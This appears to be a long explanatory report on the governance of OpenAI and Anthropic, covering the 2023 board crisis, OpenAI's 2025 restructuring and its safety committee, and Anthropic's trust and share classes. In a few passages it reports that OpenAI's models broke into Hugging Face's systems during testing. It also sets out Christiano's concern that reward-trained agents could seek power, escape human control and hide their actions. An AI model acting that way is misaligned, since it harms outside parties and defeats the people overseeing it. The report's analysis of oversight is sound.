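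The former directors agree that no single product or event led to the dismissal, but they connect it with safety. Toner wrote that November that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. In May 2024 she and McCauley added that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding. Part-time directors cannot inspect an AI model, so they depend on what the chief executive tells them. If they stop believing him, they can no longer judge whether anything the company does is safe, even if they have no particular worry about the next release.

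The 2026 trial added sworn testimony from people who had worked closely with Altman. Murati said that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said the problems continued after he came back. McCauley described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" that had spread from Altman to others in the company.

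Altman said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and put the conflict down to misunderstandings (quoted in Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawsuit did not settle who was right, because it was decided on whether he had sued in time, as The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains.

### Why legal power was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman. It still had to reverse the decision within days.

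The nonprofit controlled a company whose value lay mostly in what its staff knew, and it could not make them stay. An employee who resigns alone gives up a job and changes nothing. Signing a letter threatening to resign is much less risky when hundreds of colleagues are also signing, especially if the threat is conditional and they may never have to carry it out. About 95% of the staff signed, so the directors had to assume that the company might soon have almost no employees.

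Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares that would value the company at $80 billion to $90 billion, and staff expected to sell part of their holdings. Suppose an employee's stake was worth $3 million in that sale, and they thought the sale had a 50% chance of collapsing without Altman and a 10% chance with him. His return would then be worth $1.2 million to them. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signers had had no such financial interest.

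Money was probably not the only motive. Many employees admired Altman, and many feared losing work they had spent years on. Sutskever held an enormous stake, but he testified that he was not worried about losing it and did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. It is impossible to tell from one letter how much each motive counted. But the capped-profit structure had given almost everyone at OpenAI a financial reason to side with whoever seemed most likely to keep the company growing, and only the independent directors had no such reason.

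Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable. Without it, 670 people would have had to find new jobs or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI and keep its people away from competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. That may well be true, but Microsoft did not need to demand anything, because its offer gave the staff somewhere to go. The jury also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed who should join the new board.

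The offer also weakened the board's best argument for holding out. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some legal basis, because the charity's purpose was that AGI should benefit humanity, which did not require OpenAI to survive.

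But OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work. Microsoft already had licences to OpenAI's technology, and it would also have had most of the researchers, in an ordinary company that no charity controlled. The power to declare AGI would not have helped either, since GPT-4 plainly did not outperform people at most economically valuable work. So even a director who cared only about the mission had good reason to give in, because the charity could still do something about safety if it controlled OpenAI with Altman in charge, but not if it controlled an empty company.

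The directors made all this worse by explaining so little. Employees, customers and Microsoft knew Altman, and the board gave them only one sentence about candour to justify dismissing him. Even Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, came to want Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that the company was at risk of falling apart. The directors may have kept quiet on legal advice or to protect their sources, but their silence meant that nobody outside the board could defend the decision.

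Lawfare concludes that companies must do more to insulate the guardians of their mission from the profit motive and the normal company hierarchy. OpenAI had insulated its directors from investors' votes, but they lacked their own source of information about the company, a successor to Altman whom the staff would accept, and a partner with no reason to hire everyone away. Some of these gaps would be hard to close. For example, an agreement by Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's staff might have broken competition law. Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, but OpenAI's directors already had all the formal authority such a committee would need.

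### Did the board get it wrong?

If, however, the directors were wrong about Altman, or lacked adequate grounds for dismissing him, then the staff corrected a serious error by a small group accountable to nobody. Governance Intelligence reports on research suggesting that unaccountable boards can destabilise companies, especially when the mission is broad and hard to measure.

The evidence behind the dismissal had weaknesses. Nearly all the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One passage repeated a story about Altman's previous job that Sutskever had heard from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He had also believed he knew Altman's position on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, should go before an internal safety board, but later realised that he did not. He told the lawyers that he had learned "the critical importance of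 firsthand knowledge".

The board did not make up for this with its own inquiries. The directors did not hear Altman or Brockman, look at their personnel files or consult Microsoft. The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

But the directors had evidence besides the memo. They knew firsthand how they had learned about ChatGPT and the investment fund, and they could ask each other what Altman had said about Toner. Murati's testimony later supported the memo's main charge. Sutskever had relied on Murati, so the two are not independent witnesses, and Musk's lawyers, who used the testimony against Altman, were working for a competitor. Still, it is unusual for so many senior colleagues to say such things about a chief executive under oath.

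The narrow majority helps explain the board's haste. A single change of mind would have split the board three to three, and the directors believed that Altman was already trying to remove one of them. They would have had to talk to Microsoft and the senior staff beforehand to win their support, and any of those people might have told Altman. Keeping the plan secret let the directors reach a decision, but they had no allies afterwards.

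The directors still had better options. Once they had the votes, they could have suspended Altman, hired outside lawyers the same day and promised to publish the findings. WilmerHale's review took three months, and a suspension that long might also have frightened the staff. But employees would have found it harder to rally against an inquiry than against an unexplained dismissal.

Both readings are probably partly right. The board's poor process explains why the revolt was so quick and nearly unanimous. The revolt's success in overturning the decision had more to do with the share sale, Microsoft's offer and the charity's lack of control over its own staff. A more careful board might have kept Altman out, but it would still have needed the consent of people it had no legal power over. One case is not enough to show how much difference better preparation would have made.

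### The replacement board

The charity's legal powers did not change after the crisis. In March 2024 the board reinstated Altman as a director and elected three others: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened its policy on conflicts of interest, created a committee on the mission and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which at least let employees report concerns without going through the chief executive.

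Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition regulators took an interest. Aprill and colleagues, writing a few weeks after the crisis, doubted whether the new directors could or would put the charity's purpose first. They thought Altman had become so powerful, inside the company and in Silicon Valley, that he was in charge rather than the board. The new directors also had good reason to be cautious about dismissing him again, given what had happened the first time.

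According to Business Insider, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, and that governments would have to regulate AI companies because the companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

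## OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control over the business. The operating company would become a typical public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already examining OpenAI's plans, and in 2025 the company dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new company, OpenAI Group.

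Both states attached conditions, and Not For Private Gain counted 20 of them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he secured ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would come first.

### Who appoints the directors

After the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N common stock, rather than from its 26% stake. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares, and can also remove directors.

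Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot elect OpenAI Group's directors, but they can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation allows shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, 78% of the other shares would be enough. Investors could use this power against a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

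Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six things OpenAI Group may not do without the Foundation's written consent:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its certificate that states its mission
- sell or merge the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock
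- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

These consent rights let the Foundation block the obvious ways around its control, such as selling the business to a company it does not control. But the rights last only while the Foundation holds Class N stock, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. The main obstacles to doing so would be the directors' duty to the mission and an attorney general willing to enforce it.

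The same rights also protect OpenAI's leaders from a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that in February 2025 OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a bid from Elon Musk. The campaigners argue that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, these rights would chiefly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

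### What counts as a safety decision

Under the capped-profit structure, the mission took precedence over profit in everything OpenAI did. OpenAI Group's directors are now required to disregard profit only when deciding safety and security issues. On everything else, including lobbying, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation would.

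The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the California Attorney General's memorandum does not define. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model before a rival does, and its testers ask for two more weeks. The rule would bar the directors from considering lost sales if they treated the release date as a safety issue, but not if they treated it as ordinary scheduling. Under paragraph 8, the rule covers every decision of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so the committee could bring the release date under the rule by taking up the question itself, if it learned of the testers' request in time.

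Paragraphs 9 to 11 set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would permit it. It can therefore act on a danger that the framework failed to anticipate, without having to show that OpenAI broke its rules.

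The SSC's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all meetings of its board and committees, and receives the same information as the board. This partly addresses the 2023 directors' complaint that they depended on what Altman chose to tell them. The chair does not have to wait for the chief executive to pass on papers, but still relies on management to prepare them.

The contract and a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 set the exact limits of these powers, but OpenAI has published neither. California's attorney general, unlike the public, is entitled to a copy of the contract and to notice before any material change in the committee's authority.

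### What the attorneys general can do

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17), which is more than Delaware law requires. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to do so every quarter.

Paragraph 19 requires that the attorney general receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any of four changes: a change in who controls OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can use that time to study the proposal, with outside experts whom the Foundation must pay for, and to ask a court to stop it, but the notice requirement does not include a veto. The San Francisco Superior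 Court hears disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more actively now, even though their role is narrower because a charity no longer manages the business. They could previously leave OpenAI alone indefinitely, but now they have regular meetings and a list of specific promises to check. They could also sue if the Foundation's directors kept someone on the company's board who was undermining the mission. That would be harder to prove than a failure to deliver a report, because directors have wide discretion over whom they appoint.

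### The nonprofit's share of the profits

The restructuring removed the profit cap, and the Foundation now holds ordinary shares that rise and fall in value with everyone else's. The earlier example of an investor who put $10 million into OpenAI can show what the nonprofit gained and lost. For simplicity, suppose that this investor was the only one. If R is the total return, I the investment, m the cap multiple and s the nonprofit's present share, then

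nonprofit's take under the cap = the larger of 0 and R − mI,

nonprofit's take now = sR.

With s at 26%, the results are:

| Total return | Nonprofit under a 100-fold cap | Nonprofit under a fivefold cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0 | $0 | $13 million |
| $500 million | $0 | $450 million | $130 million |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $4.95 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $50 billion | $49 billion | $49.95 billion | $13 billion |

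The nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap if returns are modest, because the cap would have left it with nothing, but it does far worse if returns are extreme. The two arrangements pay it the same when R = mI/(1 − s), where R is the total return, m the cap multiple, I the investment and s the nonprofit's share. That is about 135 times the investment under a 100-fold cap and 6.8 times under a fivefold one. The nonprofit gave up the most in the future for which OpenAI had designed the cap, one in which AGI made its owners enormously rich.

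Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for the real company, because the caps differed between investors and OpenAI has not disclosed them all. The example also leaves out the nonprofit's direct stake in the old company, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%, and a warrant it received in the restructuring. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant would therefore restore some of what the Foundation lost in the extreme outcomes, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers.

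Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable but easy to overstate. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a delay of a few months would cost the Foundation little unless a rival gained a lasting lead from it. Even without the warrant, the Foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest in the company's growth.

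Critics also dispute whether a 26% stake was fair payment for the nonprofit. Transformer reported Mowshowitz's argument that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company, since it was selling a claim on the trillions that AGI might earn. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Outside advisers to the Foundation's board had already examined the terms, as had the investment bank Moelis & Company, which the Delaware Department of Justice hired for its review.

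The Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026. In March the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5% of that stake. US law would require a private foundation of that size to pay out about $10 billion a year. The Foundation cannot easily turn shares in an unlisted company into cash. But Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI very soon, and a charity that exists to prepare the world for AGI has little reason to save most of its money for later.

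### A point-by-point audit

In September 2026 five lawyers and campaigners checked OpenAI's conduct against each of the 20 commitments. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail for Encode AI, and they published the audit through Not For Private Gain. They reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Commitments |
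|---|---|
| Compliant | Headquarters in California; the Foundation's control through Class N stock; an unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | Directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets kept in California; the six consents; the SSC's approval right; the SSC chair's position and access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors |
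| Partially compliant | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | Considering only the mission on safety and security; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual public report |

The auditors had opposed the restructuring, but they did not accuse OpenAI of clearly breaking any commitment. They could confirm full compliance with only five commitments, and their eight presumptions mostly reflect a lack of public information. Their most serious verdict, on the mission-only rule, rests on inference. They argue that directors who put safety first would have prevented incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company can have a bad accident even if no director weighed profit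 against safety, and minutes of the board's discussions would be much better evidence. Not For Private Gain had already asked the attorneys general in 2025 to require the SSC to record its reasons when it makes important decisions.

OpenAI has since met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. It had apparently not published the annual report by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. It is arguable whether this breaks the agreement, because the memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, and companies usually report on a year some months after it ends. The auditors listed eight subjects for the report to cover, including what "safety and security" means in the SSC's contract and how often the committee has used its powers. Outsiders could judge much more of OpenAI's record if it answered those two questions alone.

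OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the audit. It says more generally that the new structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

### The committee's record

The best evidence about the SSC is the testimony that its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

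This is more than some critics expected from a committee of part-time directors. The committee's formal power carries more weight now that it has been used, because OpenAI's managers know that a release can be delayed if they bring the committee incomplete results. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may have put up no resistance because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything that would cost the company much money. Their accepting a week's delay to an ordinary product would be much weaker evidence of the committee's authority than their accepting the cancellation of a major one.

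The SSC's most visible power, halting releases, also takes effect late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, before there was a release to halt. The SSC also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

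The committee would probably need full-time staff to learn of such problems early. By September 2026 there was no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March and had no chief executive. Its website lists three charitable programmes (life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy), none of which involves supervising the company.

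Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation in similar terms at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that OpenAI Group was the part that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to deny that the Foundation supervises safety. But he did not mention the Foundation's power to halt unsafe releases, which is the main power over the business that it kept in 2025.

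Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board has the final say. So if the SSC lacks staff, it may be because the Foundation's directors never asked for them.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano is a leading alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government on AI. He is now one of two Foundation directors, out of eleven, who do not also sit on the board of OpenAI Group.

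In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave an unusually bleak account of why he had accepted the position. OpenAI has predicted that AI might fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks this could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their own successors. If this feedback were strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, the field might advance further in six months than it had in nearly a decade, which would result in superintelligence.

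Christiano's other premise is that developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power, escape human control and hide what they have done. He considers recent incidents public evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility. He expects that if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it and "most people could die".

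Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. He warned that they are his personal beliefs and do not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. They are still remarkable figures for a director to publish about the industry he helps oversee. California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in November, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quoted his warning about loss of control.

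Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he believes it could reduce the risk substantially by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He thinks reaching an acceptable level would also require coordination between companies and between countries. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

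His appointment gives the SSC expertise in the risk it most needs to understand, and a member who has publicly committed to taking that risk seriously. He would find it hard to stay on the committee and say nothing if he thought it was failing. But his formal power is limited, because the nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote him and Kolter on the Foundation's board. Outsiders also cannot tell how often he votes against a release. His presence may reassure regulators and recruits even if the committee changes nothing, which is a long-standing objection to safety-minded people working for AI developers.

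### One group of directors on two boards

The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI says it overlapped the boards to "avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The events of 2023 give that argument some weight, since directors who also sit on the company's board should be better informed than the old board was. But Kolter's position shows that a Foundation director can attend the company's meetings without owing duties to its shareholders, so the Foundation could have stayed informed with less overlap.

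Directors who sit on both boards should face no legal conflict between their two roles on safety and security, because both boards must consider only the mission on these matters. The roles conflict more sharply over money, because the same people decide how much help the company owes the Foundation and whether the Foundation has asked for enough. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in the directors' duties to each board, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

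A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only manager on the board, so it easily meets the employment requirement. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, are less clearly independent because they run financial companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

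*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the agreements, lists other conflicts. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Altman also has about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, from which OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity. In all, he holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

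The report card claims the same authorship as a May 2026 letter to Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI sent him such a letter, so the coalition very probably wrote the card. It has also asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

Some of OpenAI's leaders hold stakes in its suppliers, which gives them a personal reason to want it to buy more computing power, and a company that slows down its training needs less. OpenAI needs vast numbers of chips and has few places to buy them, so these stakes do not prove that it overpaid. The mission-only rule bars directors from considering "any other interest" on safety issues, which must include their own investments, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI enforces this because it has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

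The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. This is fair on board overlap, since the memorandum required two nonprofit-only directors and OpenAI supplied exactly two. Two other claims go too far. The first is the claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, when OpenAI removed it only from the description in a tax return and left the certificate unchanged. The second is that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum only obliges OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, which is a weaker protection if the Foundation asks for little. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card directly.

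### The planned stock market listing

On the day of the restructuring, Altman said that OpenAI would probably have to sell shares to the public to raise the money it needed. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its value as $852 billion. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not decided when to list. By September, press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner.

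A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public shareholders would have no right to elect directors, and the Foundation could still appoint the board if it sold its entire 26% stake. Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar, both members of EyesOnOpenAI, warn in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that investors may not realise that a charity controls the company and has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. The structure is meant to protect the mission through that duty.

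The listing could still weaken the Foundation indirectly. Its stake would shrink if OpenAI issued new shares or the Foundation sold some of its own to pay for charitable work, making it easier for other shareholders to assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. The SSC's approval right is also less secure than the power to appoint directors, because it comes from a contract that the two boards could rewrite. California's attorney general would get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but could block it only by going to court. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights will survive.

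An ordinary sale of new shares would apparently not require 21 days' notice to California, since it is not one of the four changes in paragraph 19. The sale would need the Foundation's consent if the company rewrote its governance guidelines for it, as companies often do before going public. The campaigners want the Foundation to publish any consent it gives.

A stock market listing would let more shareholders sue over the public benefit. While OpenAI Group is unlisted, suing requires 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Once it is listed, $2 million in shares would be enough. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, but so could a hedge fund that wanted faster growth. The mission-only rule should protect directors against the hedge fund on safety and security issues, which gives them another reason to care how broadly a court would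 interpret "safety and security".

A listing might also make public some information that outsiders have been unable to find out. A company that lists in the United States has to disclose its governance risks and its dealings with its own directors, so OpenAI's prospectus could reveal the size of the Foundation's warrant or the terms of the SSC's contract. Bracy and Aguilar have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. The commission has meanwhile proposed to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies when they list.

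## Anthropic's trust and its classes of shares

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised nearly $120 billion.

Anthropic has no parent charity. Its seven co-founders control most of the ordinary shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, published in the week of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who could say no if the company's mission and its commercial interests conflicted. Formally the board can, so a lot depends on who can appoint, replace and outvote its members.

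### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that a company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over how its decisions affect them, but the general public cannot. It expected AI's harms and benefits to the public to be unusually large. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider these effects, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no interest in profit.

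An early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. The company spent the next two years revising it with outside lawyers. In 2023 it issued a special class of shares, Class T, to a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company.

The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects, which is a broader job than arguing for safety. OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety and security issues is stricter.

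Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It intended the trust for extreme events, such as making sure that the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 2026 prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. A release date can involve both commercial strategy and catastrophic risk. If the trustees object to one, they can advise the company's leaders but must rely on the directors to stop it.

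### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

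Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who does little, but a majority could also use them to remove a persistent dissenter within a year.

Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original five. The others in office at the listing were:

- **Richard Fontaine**, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
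- **Ben Bernanke**, former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
- **Christopher Stubbs**, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, and who joined in October 2026

The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

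Trustees own no shares in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026), so they do not profit when the share price rises. But Cuéllar's move from the trust to the company suggests another possible conflict of interest, because a trustee who might like to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no sign that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two jobs would remove most of the doubt.

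The company also keeps some influence over who joins the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments. The final prospectus requires them to give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, according to Zinner. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's own power.

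### From one director to four

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised, and the trust was to have its majority within four years. Anthropic thought a young company works best with few people to consult, and it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

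The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors it had chosen a majority for the first time. The other three it had chosen were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

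The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to a forum user, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If they split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie. The trust therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to for at least four months in 2026, while Anthropic prepared its listing.

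The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and a sale of most of the company's shares. The business magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It probably can, but only if the trustees persuade their directors on the board to vote against the action, or replace them in time.

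To judge such an action, the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. On paper, the trustees are better placed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

### How others can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust or its powers:

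1. The trustees and the shareholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it. This is possible only until the trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of shareholders votes for it, whether or not the trustees agree.

Anthropic calls the third a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

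If those rules still apply, the second method ended in February 2026, and any change now needs the shareholders' approval. This makes control of the shareholders' votes much more important, and the listing gave the founders most of those votes.

### The five classes

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

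| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
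| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

The "general vote" covers shareholder proposals, other matters put to shareholders as a body, and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

These terms hardly changed before the listing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gives the five classes the same rights as before, and Zinner found the same division of power in the final version. The changes were mostly to the size of the sale. In the amendment, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day it settled on 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and the banks that ran the sale then took up their option on another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026).

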